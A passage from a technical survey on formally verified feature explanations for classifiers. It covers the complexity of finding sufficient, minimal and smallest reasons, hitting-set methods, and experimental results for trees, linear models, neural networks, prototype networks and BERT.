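| x₁=1, x₂=0, x₃=1, x₄=0 | x₂, x₄ |
| x₁=1, x₂=1, x₃=0, x₄=0 | x₃, x₄ |
| x₁=1, x₂=1, x₃=1, x₄=0 | x₄ |

Freezing any feature in a row's right-hand column blocks that row's leaf, so a set is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every row. The set {x₁, x₄} meets this condition, but {x₃, x₄} has no feature from the first row, so a plant with unscented flowers and many leaves could still get a "no". The work of checking a set grows with the number of leaves times the depth of the tree, so the whole deletion algorithm runs in polynomial time.

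Trees trained on real data usually compare numbers with thresholds, and PyXAI turns each threshold into a separate yes/no feature. In an example using the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, PyXAI finds a reason with four conditions but prints only three, presumably because two of them concern the number of prior offences and one implies the other. If a check treats the thresholds as unrelated, it allows impossible inputs, such as a person with no prior offences who also has more than one. The reason it finds may then include a condition that is needed only to rule out those impossible inputs.

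#### Linear classifiers

As explained earlier, checking a linear classifier only requires setting all the free features to their worst values. Suppose the instance's weighted total is above the classifier's threshold by a margin m. For each feature i, let dᵢ be the most that the total can fall when only feature i changes. A set S is sufficient when

$$\sum_{i\notin S} d_i \;\le\; m,$$

assuming that a total exactly at the threshold still counts as a yes. One addition per free feature settles it.

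The margin limits how much freeing features can lower the total. In the earlier model with 1,000 features, the instance's total was 1,999 and the threshold was 1,250, so the margin is 749. Freeing the heavily weighted first feature could lower the total by 1,000, which is too much. Freeing any other feature could lower it by only 1, so the algorithm frees the first 749 of these and keeps the last 250. The order of the list alone determines which of the many tied reasons the algorithm returns.

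#### Random forests and boosted trees

A random forest predicts by a vote among many trees. Checking each tree separately isn't enough, because a single input has to change enough votes at once to change the prediction. With 100 trees of 50 leaves each, there are up to 50¹⁰⁰ combinations of one leaf per tree.

Researchers therefore give the question to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula. The formula requires that the features in S keep their values, that each tree reaches one of its leaves, and that most trees vote for another class. If the solver proves that no input satisfies the formula, S is sufficient. Boosted trees add up numerical scores instead of counting votes, so they need SMT solvers, which also handle arithmetic.

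This check is coNP-complete. It is in coNP because one counterexample is enough to show that a set is insufficient. It is also as hard as any problem in coNP, which can be shown using a logical formula with m clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold. Each clause becomes a small tree that votes yes when the clause holds, and m − 1 added trees always vote no, so the forest predicts yes only if all m clauses hold. For an instance that violates some clause, the forest predicts no, and the empty set is sufficient exactly when nothing satisfies the formula. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable in this way is a standard coNP-complete problem.

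#### Neural networks

Most exact methods cover networks built from ReLU neurons, which output a weighted sum a if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, describe each such neuron with linear constraints and one yes/no variable z. If a lies between l and u, the output y satisfies

$$y\ge a,\qquad y\ge 0,\qquad y\le a-l(1-z),\qquad y\le u z,\qquad z\in\{0,1\}.$$

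Setting z = 1 forces y = a, and setting z = 0 forces y = 0. A mixed-integer programming solver then searches for an input that agrees with the instance on S but for which some other class scores at least as high as the predicted one. If no such input exists, S is sufficient.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur point out that if the allowed inputs are those within a small distance of the instance, checking whether a set of features is sufficient is the same problem as verifying that a network is robust. Any robustness verifier can therefore do the check. It is difficult because each neuron can be on or off, so the number of patterns can double with every added neuron.

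| Model | Sufficiency check for one instance | Complexity of one check |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | compare with every leaf of another class | polynomial time |
| Linear classifier | worst-case sum | polynomial time |
| Random forest, boosted trees | SAT or SMT solver | coNP-complete |
| ReLU network | mixed-integer solver or verifier | coNP-complete |

### Faster proofs for neural networks

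Some verifiers save time by calculating a range that is sure to contain each neuron's output but may be too wide. Such a verifier never confirms an insufficient set of features, but it may fail to confirm a sufficient one. A deletion algorithm that relies on it therefore returns a sufficient set, but may keep features that could be removed.

Gomes and colleagues avoid the spare features by calling the exact solver whenever the quick check fails. Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. One hidden neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and the other computes x₁ − x₂, or 0 if that is negative. The first class's score is the sum of the two neurons, and the second's is their difference.

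For the instance (0.7, 0.2), the scores are 1.4 and 0.4. If x₁ stays at 0.7 and x₂ varies, the first score lies between 1.1 and 1.7 and the second between 0.4 and 1.0. These ranges don't overlap, so x₂ can be dropped without calling the solver. If x₂ stays at 0.2 and x₁ varies, the ranges are 0.2 to 1.4 and −0.3 to 0.9, which overlap, so a solver call is needed. (The paper prints narrower ranges, but they overlap too.) x₁ has to stay, because the two scores are equal when it is 0.

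They compared this with the exact method of Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva on very small networks. Both methods return the same minimal reasons.

| Dataset and network | Instances | Exact solver only | With quick checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar, 3 layers of 4 neurons | 21 | 6 s | 13 s |
| MNIST digits, 4 layers of 8 | 20 | 1,456 s | 2,444 s |
| MNIST digits, 6 layers of 8 | 20 | 9,171 s | 2,513 s |
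| Small digits, 6 layers of 12 | 180 | 3,505 s | 376 s |

The quick checks save time on the larger networks but add time on the smaller ones. In Gomes and colleagues' own figures for the third network in the table, the solver accounts for only 0.13 of the 2,513 seconds. This suggests that calculating the ranges and simplifying the constraints adds more than the "minimal overhead" they describe. Even with the improvement, one MNIST image takes about two minutes on a network with fewer than 50 hidden neurons.

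#### FAME

Boumazouza and colleagues designed FAME for larger networks. They allow each pixel to change only slightly (by at most 0.05 for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1), so the reasons FAME finds hold only near the original image.

FAME frees many pixels at once, so it has to check them together. Two features can each be safe to free alone but not together, like x₁ and x₂ in the orchid tree. For each rival class, FAME uses existing verification software to find a linear upper bound on that class's lead over the predicted class. Each free pixel can raise this bound by a known maximum amount. If every rival's bound stays at or below zero even when all the free pixels raise it as much as they can, the prediction is safe. This is the same worst-case sum as for linear classifiers, with a separate limit for each rival class.

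The linear functions fit the network more closely when fewer pixels can vary. FAME therefore limits how many additional pixels may change, frees as many as the budgets allow, recalculates the functions and repeats. When it finishes, it can pass the result to VeriX+, which uses an exact verifier to remove any unnecessary pixels. The table shows the average number of features in a reason and the average time for two sets of images, MNIST digits and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The averages exclude images for which no allowed change can alter the prediction.

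| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

FAME's explanations are larger on the third network, although the paper says that FAME "consistently" produces smaller ones. The first and last columns both contain minimal reasons, but their sizes differ because the two procedures free the features in a different order. On the first network, this changes the average size from 280 pixels to 224.

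Boumazouza and colleagues also measure how far FAME's sets are from minimal, and report an average distance of 44 pixels for the first MNIST network and 104 for the second. These numbers appear to count the pixels still in doubt after a quick search for counterexamples, which makes them a worst case. VeriX+ actually removed far fewer pixels, averaging 0.7 and 8.6 for the two MNIST networks and almost zero for the traffic signs, so FAME's sets were already close to minimal on these networks.

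The largest network in the experiments was a small ResNet, with two residual blocks, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. FAME freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels in a single round, but repeated rounds raised this to 476, in about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor. The paper gives 241 free pixels for the complete procedure, without explaining why the extra steps led to fewer. Either way, the reason contains more than half of the image. Nobody knows how many of those pixels are unnecessary, because VeriX+, the exact tool that could determine this, consistently ran out of time or memory.

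Another option is to choose a model that is easier to check, such as a neural additive model, which uses a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs. The worst case for a set of free features is then the sum of their individual worst cases, as in a linear classifier. One can rank the features by their worst-case effect on the prediction, then use binary search to find how many to free. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports that its method needs only a logarithmic number of verification queries, each covering just one of the small networks. However, a purely additive model can't represent interactions between features. The paper also says that verification in general does "not yet scale to state-of-the-art models".

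### Networks that output their own sufficient set

Bassan, Eliav and Gur give up the proof. To train the network described earlier, which selects its own sufficient set, they minimise

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{faith}} + \xi\,L_{\text{card}},$$

where the terms penalise wrong predictions, insufficient sets and large sets, in that order. In the strictest version, the second term uses an adversarial attack, which is a search for small changes to the unselected pixels that alter the output.

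| Images | Share of pixels selected | Sets that withstood the attack | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 points |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 points |

The explanation takes a tiny fraction of a second because the model outputs it with the prediction. Computing the sufficient input subsets of Carter, Mueller and colleagues took over four minutes per ImageNet image on an ordinary network, and 77.3% of the subsets withstood the attack.

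On ImageNet, though, attacks showed that about one set in five was not sufficient. The others may also be insufficient, because an attack can miss a counterexample. Nothing ensures that the sets are minimal, because the network never tests whether it could drop a feature.

On MNIST, 1.4% is about 11 pixels, compared with 225 for FAME, even though Bassan, Eliav and Gur allowed larger changes to each pixel (0.12 instead of 0.05). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they trained their network to withstand such changes, while FAME explains existing networks. FAME's average also leaves out the easiest images, and FAME proves that the pixels it selects are sufficient.

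#### Language models

The same paper includes experiments with BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers trained it to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and to judge how two sentences are logically related. They tested the selected words in two ways:

| Task | Other words replaced by | Share of text selected | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | a mask token | 29% | 98.1% |
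| Film reviews | random words | 50% | 95.7% |
| Sentence pairs | a mask token | 39% | 95.9% |
| Sentence pairs | random words | 54% | 95.4% |

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. These are success rates on test data and guarantee nothing about a particular review.

Post-hoc methods did worse on an ordinary BERT. Anchors, a popular tool that searches for short sufficient rules, selected about 1% of each review, but those words preserved the prediction under masking only 40% of the time. It also hit the ten-minute time limit on a fifth of the reviews.

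La Malfa and colleagues sought proofs for text classifiers in 2021, but Bassan, Eliav and Gur list that work among methods for small networks. Provable methods depend on verification, which is still too limited to provide proofs for today's large language models. BERT's success rates are also weak evidence about those models, which write open-ended text instead of choosing between two or three labels.

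### Reasons made of prototypes or concepts

A list of 500 pixels is hard to read even when it comes with a proof. Some researchers therefore look for sufficient sets of larger units inside the network, which can also take much less computation to check.

A prototype network compares parts of an image with prototypes, which are stored examples from its training data. Each prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any part of the image, and a linear layer turns the activations into class scores. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a made-up network that classifies two kinds of penguin.

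| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. ProtoPNet, the original network of this type, explains a prediction by showing the prototypes with the highest activations. With one prototype, the explanation would be "royal beak, 8", which implies that every other activation is at most 8. This explanation isn't sufficient, because if the two emperor prototypes had activations of 6 and 7, emperor would win by 137 to 115.

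Adding the next prototype on the list fixes this. If the royal beak is at 8 and the emperor neck patch is at 3, all the others are at most 3. In the worst case for royal, the emperor beak and the black back are at 3 and the royal crest is at 0. Royal still scores higher, 95 to 81, so the two prototypes are sufficient together. The neck patch is evidence against the prediction, but including it helps because it limits how active the remaining prototypes can be.

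The check needs no solver because it is another worst-case sum. It covers every image that produces such activations, without analyzing the much larger network that computes them. But a person can't verify the conditions by looking at the picture, and has to run the network to find that the royal beak has an activation of 8. The worst case may also combine activations that no image could produce, which makes some reasons longer than necessary.

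ProtoPNet usually shows about ten prototypes, but on real images, Soria and colleagues found that a sufficient reason needed more than that on average for six of their seven datasets, including 78 for pet breeds and 239 for bird species. These averages show that ten prototypes are often too few, but they don't establish the researchers' conclusion that nearly all of the original explanations are misleading. The evidence is especially weak for the car dataset, where correct predictions needed only 12.3 prototypes on average. Wrong predictions needed longer reasons than correct ones, so a long reason might be a sign that a prediction is wrong.

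*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other prototype networks and found that the number of prototypes needed depends heavily on the network's design. For bird species, ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes on average, while PIP-Net needed 18 and took about a second. Most of PIP-Net's weights are zero and none are negative, so the unlisted prototypes are less able to change the result. More elaborate versions of the method, which use the distances between prototypes, timed out on this dataset for two of the five networks.

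*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses named concepts, such as "harbour" or "forest". It represents each concept as a direction in the network's internal activations, with the help of CLIP, a model that links images to text. A set of concepts is sufficient if the prediction stays the same no matter which of the other concepts are erased. For some pictures of ships, {harbour} was sufficient, which suggests that the model relies more on the surroundings than on the ship.

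With 30 other concepts, there are over a billion combinations to erase. Canizales and colleagues run the model only once, with all the other concepts erased. This is valid if restoring a concept never turns the original prediction into a different one. They support this assumption with experiments but don't prove it, so their sets may not be sufficient if it fails. They also check only altered versions of the image in question, so {harbour} doesn't guarantee that the model will label another picture of a harbour as a ship.

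## Finding the smallest reason and testing whether it is unique

The deletion algorithm returns a minimal reason, but it doesn't show whether a shorter one exists or whether the one it found is unique. For most models, finding the shortest reason is much harder than finding a minimal one. Testing whether a minimal reason is unique is fairly easy.

### Why the smallest reason is harder to find

Deletion can stop at a reason that is not the smallest. For the orchid with all four properties, it returns {x₂, x₃, x₄} if it drops x₁ first. Getting from there to the shorter reason {x₁, x₄} would require putting x₁ back and removing x₂ and x₃. A search for the smallest reason may have to compare many such sets that cannot be reached from one another by deletion.

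Deciding whether a prediction has a sufficient set of at most k features takes polynomial time for linear classifiers, but it is NP-complete for decision trees and Σ₂ᵖ-complete (a level above NP) for neural networks.

#### Linear classifiers

In a linear classifier, freeing feature i can lower the total by at most dᵢ, and the free features together must not lower it by more than the margin m. Freeing features in increasing order of dᵢ, and stopping before the sum exceeds m, frees as many as possible. The features that remain frozen are a smallest reason, because any other group of free features of the same size could lower the total by at least as much.

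Suppose a classifier of four yes/no features outputs 1 if

$$4x_1+3x_2+3x_3+x_4\ \ge\ 6,$$

and the instance is (1,1,1,1). In the worst case every free feature is 0, so a set is sufficient exactly when its own weights add up to at least 6. No single feature is enough. The table shows all the pairs.

| Frozen features | Sum of weights | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 7 | yes |
| x₁, x₃ | 7 | yes |
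| x₂, x₃ | 6 | yes |
| x₁, x₄ | 5 | no |
| x₂, x₄ | 4 | no |
| x₃, x₄ | 4 | no |

Three reasons tie for smallest, and one of them, {x₂, x₃}, omits x₁, the feature with the largest weight. A program that frees the features with the smallest weights first would free x₄ and then either x₂ or x₃. It would always keep x₁ and never return {x₂, x₃}, so a user might wrongly conclude that x₁ was essential.

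The weights are misleading here because the total reaches 6 exactly when at least two of the first three features are 1, and x₄ never changes the output. Weights of 1, 1, 1 and 0 with a threshold of 2 would give the same output for every input. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* uses that version as an example, with the same three-way tie.

For linear classifiers, one more check shows whether the smallest reason found by this method is tied with another of the same size. The check is to swap the reason's feature with the smallest dᵢ for the free feature with the largest. Apart from the original reason, no set of that size comes closer to being sufficient, so if this one is not sufficient, there is no tie. In the example, swapping x₂ for x₃ in {x₁, x₂} gives another sufficient set, so there is a tie. If the threshold were 4, the smallest reason would be {x₁}, and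 swapping x₁ for x₂ would give only 3, so {x₁} would be the only smallest reason.

#### Decision trees

As the orchid example showed, each leaf of another class in a decision tree has a list of features that can block it, and a sufficient set contains at least one feature from every list. Such a set is called a hitting set, so the smallest reason is the smallest hitting set. Finding the smallest hitting set is a classic NP-hard problem.

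This doesn't yet prove that the problem is hard for trees, because the lists that come from trees might all be easy. But we can turn any k lists of features into a tree. The tree first tests k − 1 extra "switch" features, one after another. If the first switch is on, the tree goes to a branch for the first list, which outputs "no" only if all the features in that list are 0. If the switch is off, the tree tests the second switch, and so on. If all the switches are off, it goes to the branch for the last list.

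In the instance, all the switches are off and all the other features are 1, so the output is "yes". If the switches are free, an input can reach any branch, so the frozen features must include at least one from every list. Freezing a switch closes one branch, but freezing a feature from that branch's list also takes only one feature, so freezing switches can't make the reason smaller. The smallest reason therefore has the same size as the smallest hitting set, and a fast method for finding the smallest reason in trees would solve every hitting-set problem quickly.

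The same construction can produce many ties. With ten lists of two features each and no features in common, the tree has 29 features and only 59 nodes. A smallest reason includes one of three features for each of the first nine lists (either listed feature or the switch) and one of two for the last. This gives 2 × 3⁹ = 39,366 smallest reasons, each with ten features. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* uses a different family of trees to prove that the number of smallest reasons can grow exponentially.

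#### Neural networks

For a neural network, checking whether one candidate reason is sufficient is coNP-complete. Finding the smallest reason requires a search that solves this problem for each candidate, which is why it is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy.

Even checking that a given set is a smallest reason can be hard, because it requires ruling out every smaller set, including those that share no features with it. Arenas and colleagues prove that this check is coNP-hard even for decision trees.

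### Testing whether there is only one minimal reason

The test for whether a minimal reason is unique uses the necessary features, those that appear in every minimal reason. Bassan and colleagues prove that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the output. There is exactly one minimal reason if and only if the necessary features are together sufficient.

To prove this, suppose first that N is sufficient. Every minimal reason contains N by definition, and it can't contain anything else because the extra features would be unnecessary. So every minimal reason equals N.

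Now suppose there is only one minimal reason. The features that appear in every minimal reason are then the features of that one. So N is that reason, and it is sufficient.

With n features, the test takes n checks to find N and one more to see whether N is sufficient. If the features are yes/no, each of the first n checks only requires running the model with one feature flipped. For a neural network with 100 such features, the test takes one run for the original output, 100 runs with a feature flipped, and one call to a verifier.

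Here is the test applied to four earlier examples:

| Instance | Necessary features | Are they sufficient? | Minimal reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicant with a score of 750 and 60,000 in the bank | none | no | 3 |
| Loan applicant with a score of 650 and 10,000 in the bank | age, purpose | yes | 1 |
| Orchid with all four properties | x₄ | no | 2 |
| Four-weight classifier, (1,1,1,1) | none | no | 3 |

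The test shows only whether there is one minimal reason or more than one. The exact numbers in the last column come from listing the reasons.

If a minimal reason R is known, the test takes even less computation. Only features in R can be necessary, so it is enough to change each of those alone. If each can change the output, R is the only minimal reason. If some feature i in R can't, all the features except i are sufficient together, and running the deletion algorithm on them gives a second minimal reason without i.

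Suppose deletion has returned {x₂, x₃, x₄} for the orchid. Changing x₂ alone leaves the answer at "yes", so x₂ isn't necessary. The algorithm then starts again from {x₁, x₃, x₄}, drops x₃, and returns {x₁, x₄}.

Checking whether there are reasons beyond those already known can be much harder. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* proves that for monotone classifiers, deciding whether a given feature belongs to any minimal reason is NP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula with k variables into a classifier and an instance with k obvious two-feature reasons. One extra feature belongs to a minimal reason exactly when the formula has a solution. Any reason other than the k obvious ones must contain this feature, so deciding whether the list of k reasons is missing one is also NP-hard.

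#### Where the test fails

The proof relies on the fact that adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. This remains true when only realistic inputs count, so the test still works if it changes a single feature only in ways that produce another realistic input. For the two always-equal features described earlier, N is empty and the empty set isn't sufficient, so the test correctly shows that there is more than one minimal reason.

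With masked or δ-sufficient sets, adding a feature can make a sufficient set insufficient, so the test can give a wrong answer. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if an odd number of its three yes/no features are 1, and the instance is (1,1,1). The table shows what happens when the other features are masked with 0, and when each is independently 1 with probability 0.1.

| Number of features frozen at 1 | Output with the others masked | Probability of output 1 with the others random |
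|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.244 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Each feature is sufficient alone, so three reasons with one feature each tie for smallest. The test would wrongly give {x₁, x₂, x₃} as the only minimal reason, because masking any one feature changes the output, which makes all three look necessary, and together they are sufficient. The same error occurs for δ-sufficient sets if δ is 0.8. Under strict sufficiency the test is correct, because any free feature can change whether the count is odd.

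This classifier is artificial, but a real image network can also stop predicting a class when more pixels become visible, as the ladybug photograph described earlier shows.

### Contrastive sets and hitting sets

If there is only one minimal reason, it is also the only smallest reason. The smallest reason can also be unique when there are several minimal reasons, as with the orchid, whose two minimal reasons differ in size. To test whether the smallest reason is unique, one has to compare the sizes of the reasons, which most methods do using contrastive sets.

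A contrastive set is minimal if no smaller part of it is contrastive. The orchid's minimal contrastive sets are {x₄}, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. Changing x₄ alone turns the "yes" into a "no". Changing x₁ alone doesn't, because x₂, x₃ and x₄ still guarantee a "yes", so x₂ or x₃ must change too.

A set of features S is sufficient exactly when it hits every minimal contrastive set, so the minimal reasons are the minimal hitting sets of those contrastive sets. If S isn't sufficient, some change to the features outside S changes the output, so those features include a minimal contrastive set that S doesn't hit. Conversely, if S doesn't hit some contrastive set, changing the features in that set can change the output while S stays fixed, so S isn't sufficient.

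For the orchid, every hitting set must contain x₄. To hit the other two contrastive sets, it also needs either x₁ or both x₂ and x₃. The two minimal reasons are therefore {x₁, x₄} and {x₂, x₃, x₄}.

The relationship also holds in reverse, since a set is contrastive exactly when it hits every minimal reason. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, write this duality as two equations:

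$$\mathbb{A}=\text{MHS}(\mathbb{C}),\qquad \mathbb{C}=\text{MHS}(\mathbb{A}),$$

where 𝔸 is the collection of minimal reasons, ℂ is the collection of minimal contrastive sets, and MHS stands for "minimal hitting sets".

A prediction can have far more minimal reasons than minimal contrastive sets. In a decision tree, each leaf of another class gives one contrastive set, and the minimal sets are those that contain no other, so there are never more of them than there are leaves. The 59-node tree described above has ten minimal contrastive sets but 39,366 minimal reasons. For trees, it is therefore easier to list every minimal way to change a decision than every minimal reason for it.

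Even with a complete list of contrastive sets, the reasons can be hard to count. Yu, Farr and colleagues consider the case where every minimal contrastive set has two features. If each feature is drawn as a point and each contrastive set as a line between two points, a minimal reason is a minimal set of points that touches every line. Counting such sets is #P-complete, which is usually taken as stronger evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. They prove that calculating the share of minimal reasons that contain a given feature is also #P-hard.

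### Listing the minimal reasons

For a random forest or a neural network, the contrastive sets aren't known in advance. The usual algorithm finds them as it goes along. It keeps one list of contrastive sets and one of minimal reasons, both empty at first:

1. Find the smallest set H that hits every contrastive set on the list and doesn't contain any reason on the list. If there is no such set, stop.
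2. Check whether H is sufficient.
3. If it is, add H to the list of reasons.
4. If it isn't, the features outside H form a contrastive set. Remove features from it until it is minimal, then add it to the list of contrastive sets.
5. Go back to step 1.

Here is one possible run for the orchid:

| Round | H | Sufficient? | Added to the lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty set | no | contrastive set {x₄} |
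| 2 | {x₄} | no | contrastive set {x₁, x₃} |
| 3 | {x₃, x₄} | no | contrastive set {x₁, x₂} |
| 4 | {x₁, x₄} | yes | reason {x₁, x₄} |
| 5 | {x₂, x₃, x₄} | yes | reason {x₂, x₃, x₄} |
| 6 | none left | | |

In round 3, the algorithm could equally well have chosen {x₁, x₄}, which also has two features and hits both known contrastive sets. It would then have found the same two reasons, with the steps in a slightly different order.

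The reasons appear in order of size, smallest first. Every reason not yet found hits all the known contrastive sets, so H is never larger than the smallest remaining reason. If H is sufficient, it is one of the smallest remaining reasons. The first reason found is therefore a smallest reason, and any others of the same size appear before H grows. In the example, H grows to three features in round 5, so {x₁, x₄} is the only smallest reason.

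Even in an unfinished run, the size of H is a lower bound on the size of the remaining reasons. After round 2, for instance, we already know that the orchid has no one-feature reason.

*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) uses this approach to explain finite automata, which are machines that read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it. Each position in the word is a feature. The method saves time by first finding all the contrastive sets that contain a single feature. These features are the necessary features from the uniqueness test.

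In one of their examples, an automaton rejects the word "accc". It accepts "bccc", which changes only the first letter, and no other single change works, so the search can start with H = {1}. This isn't sufficient, because the automaton also accepts "abcd", which keeps the first letter but changes the second and fourth. Those two letters become a new contrastive set. The next two candidates, {1, 2} and {1, 4}, are both sufficient, and the search ends.

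In their tests on network traffic, DNA sequences, mazes and random automata, listing everything took an average of 19.4 seconds with this head start and 21.6 without it. These averages cover only runs that finished within ten minutes, so a method that solves more of the hard cases can look slower. The head start made a large difference for network traffic but didn't help with mazes.

Their experiments also used a version of step 1 that takes less computation, in which H must be a minimal hitting set but need not be a smallest one. This version still finds every minimal reason, but not in order of size.

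#### When there is no time to finish

The algorithm can also swap the two lists, using hitting sets of the known reasons as candidates and testing whether each is contrastive. Each candidate that fails leads to a new minimal reason. In *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) recommend this version when there isn't time to find every reason. It finds reasons from the start, while the original version often has to collect many contrastive sets before it finds its first reason.

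Later in a run, the swapped version produces mostly contrastive sets and few new reasons. Yu, Farr and colleagues therefore start with it and switch to the original version when new reasons become rare.

Stopping early gives a correct but possibly incomplete list. If it contains two reasons, the explanation is not unique. If it contains only one, the uniqueness test can determine whether others exist, so a complete list isn't needed.

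### Listing only the ties

In a decision tree, all the contrastive sets are available from the start, so one can give the whole problem to a MaxSAT solver. Such a solver must satisfy every hard condition and satisfies as many soft conditions as possible. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* uses one hard condition for each leaf of another class, requiring at least one feature that blocks the leaf to stay frozen. It also uses one soft condition for each feature, requiring the feature to be free. The solver therefore frees as many features as possible, and the features that stay frozen are a smallest reason.

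To find all the ties:

1. Find one smallest reason and count its features, k.
2. Add a hard condition that rules out this reason by requiring at least one of its features to be free.
3. Add a hard condition that exactly k features are frozen.
4. Solve again, rule out each new reason in the same way, and stop when there is no solution.

The four-weight classifier can also be written as a tree. At least two of its first three features must change to alter the output, so the minimal contrastive sets are {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}, the same as the minimal reasons. The first call to the solver might return {x₁, x₂}. If each pair is ruled out once it is found, the next two calls return the other two pairs. The fourth call finds no solution, so exactly three reasons tie for smallest.

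For the orchid, the first call returns {x₁, x₄} and the second finds no solution, which proves that the smallest reason is unique. Two calls are always enough to tell whether there is a tie, however many reasons are tied.

The method was fast in the paper's 2021 experiments with decision trees for 90 datasets. Among the instances for which the solver listed every tied reason, the median time exceeded one second for only two datasets. The researchers stopped after 10,000 reasons per instance, and a few instances in three datasets reached that limit.

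If a model has no ready list of contrastive sets, the algorithm in the previous section can do the same. After it finds a reason of size k, it only needs to continue until H has more than k features.

### Asking for a second reason

More recent work makes it possible to request these explanations without writing a separate algorithm for each. Arenas and colleagues' 2026 query language lets a user describe the explanation they want in a formula and specify how to compare candidates. For an instance x and a known reason R, a query for a second reason looks like this in simplified notation:

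$$\min_{\subset}\ \big\{\,S : S \text{ is sufficient for } x \text{ and } R\not\subseteq S\,\big\}$$

This query searches for a sufficient set S that doesn't contain all of R and has no smaller subset with the same properties. Any such S is a minimal reason, because a smaller sufficient subset of S wouldn't contain all of R either, and the query excludes sets with such subsets.

If the query compares reasons by number of features instead of by inclusion (⊂), it returns a smallest reason other than R. Suppose R is itself a smallest reason. If the query returns a reason of the same size, there is a tie. If it returns a larger reason or none at all, R is the only smallest reason.

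Arenas and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver is enough to answer such queries for any type of yes/no model with a polynomial-time sufficiency check, including decision trees. The first query doesn't need a solver for these models, because the uniqueness test leads to a second minimal reason in polynomial time. The query that compares sizes is harder.

An earlier language, FOIL, couldn't express the smallest reason because it could compare sets only by inclusion. The proof uses a classifier that outputs 1 if all the features in either of two blocks are 1. If every feature of the instance is 1, each block is a minimal reason, and the two tie for smallest if they have the same length. For any FOIL formula, there are blocks so long that the formula gives the same result whether their lengths are equal or differ by one, so no FOIL formula can recognise every tie.

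#### A different explanation for an image

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) studies explanations based on masking and proves that, given one explanation, deciding whether a candidate is a different one is DP-complete. A DP problem combines an NP question with a coNP question. For example, deciding whether the smallest reason in a decision tree has exactly five features requires showing that a sufficient set of five exists (NP) and that no set of four is sufficient (coNP).

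Chockler and colleagues conclude that computing a second explanation is no easier than computing the first. Their proof supports this less than it seems to, because it uses the complete image as the "first explanation". A complete image is rarely a minimal explanation, so the proof doesn't rule out that having a minimal one would make the second easier to compute.

The DP result also comes from a more general definition of explanation in causal models. With one fixed mask, a single run of the network shows whether a candidate is sufficient, and one smaller sufficient subset proves that it isn't minimal. This version of the problem is in coNP, so it is probably easier than a DP-complete one, but known methods can still take exponential time because there are so many subsets.

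There can be too many explanations to list. Chockler and colleagues give the example of a classifier that checks whether at least half of an image's pixels are green. If the image is completely green, any half of its pixels is an explanation. An image of only 20 pixels would have 184,756 explanations, which they show is the most an image of that size can have.

The hitting-set algorithm doesn't work with masks either, for the same reason that the uniqueness test fails. Chockler and colleagues' tool, MultEX, uses a heuristic search instead. It first estimates how much each pixel contributes to the classification, then reveals a circular patch at a random position and enlarges it until the network returns the original class. If this doesn't work, it moves the patch towards pixels with higher estimates. Finally, it trims the patches that succeed and selects ones that don't overlap too much.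 MultEX can show that an image has more than one explanation, but not that it has only one.

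## How often several minimal reasons exist for one individual

Simple rules can give one individual too many minimal reasons to read. Counts on trained models suggest that individuals commonly have several, but the numbers depend heavily on how researchers define a reason.

### A rule that only counts

Suppose a classifier has ten yes/no features and outputs 1 if at least five of them are 1. When all ten are 1, a set of features is sufficient exactly when it contains at least five, because the others could all change to 0. Any five features therefore form a minimal reason, so 252 minimal reasons tie for smallest. With 20 features and a threshold of ten, 184,756 tie, as in the all-green image of 20 pixels described earlier.

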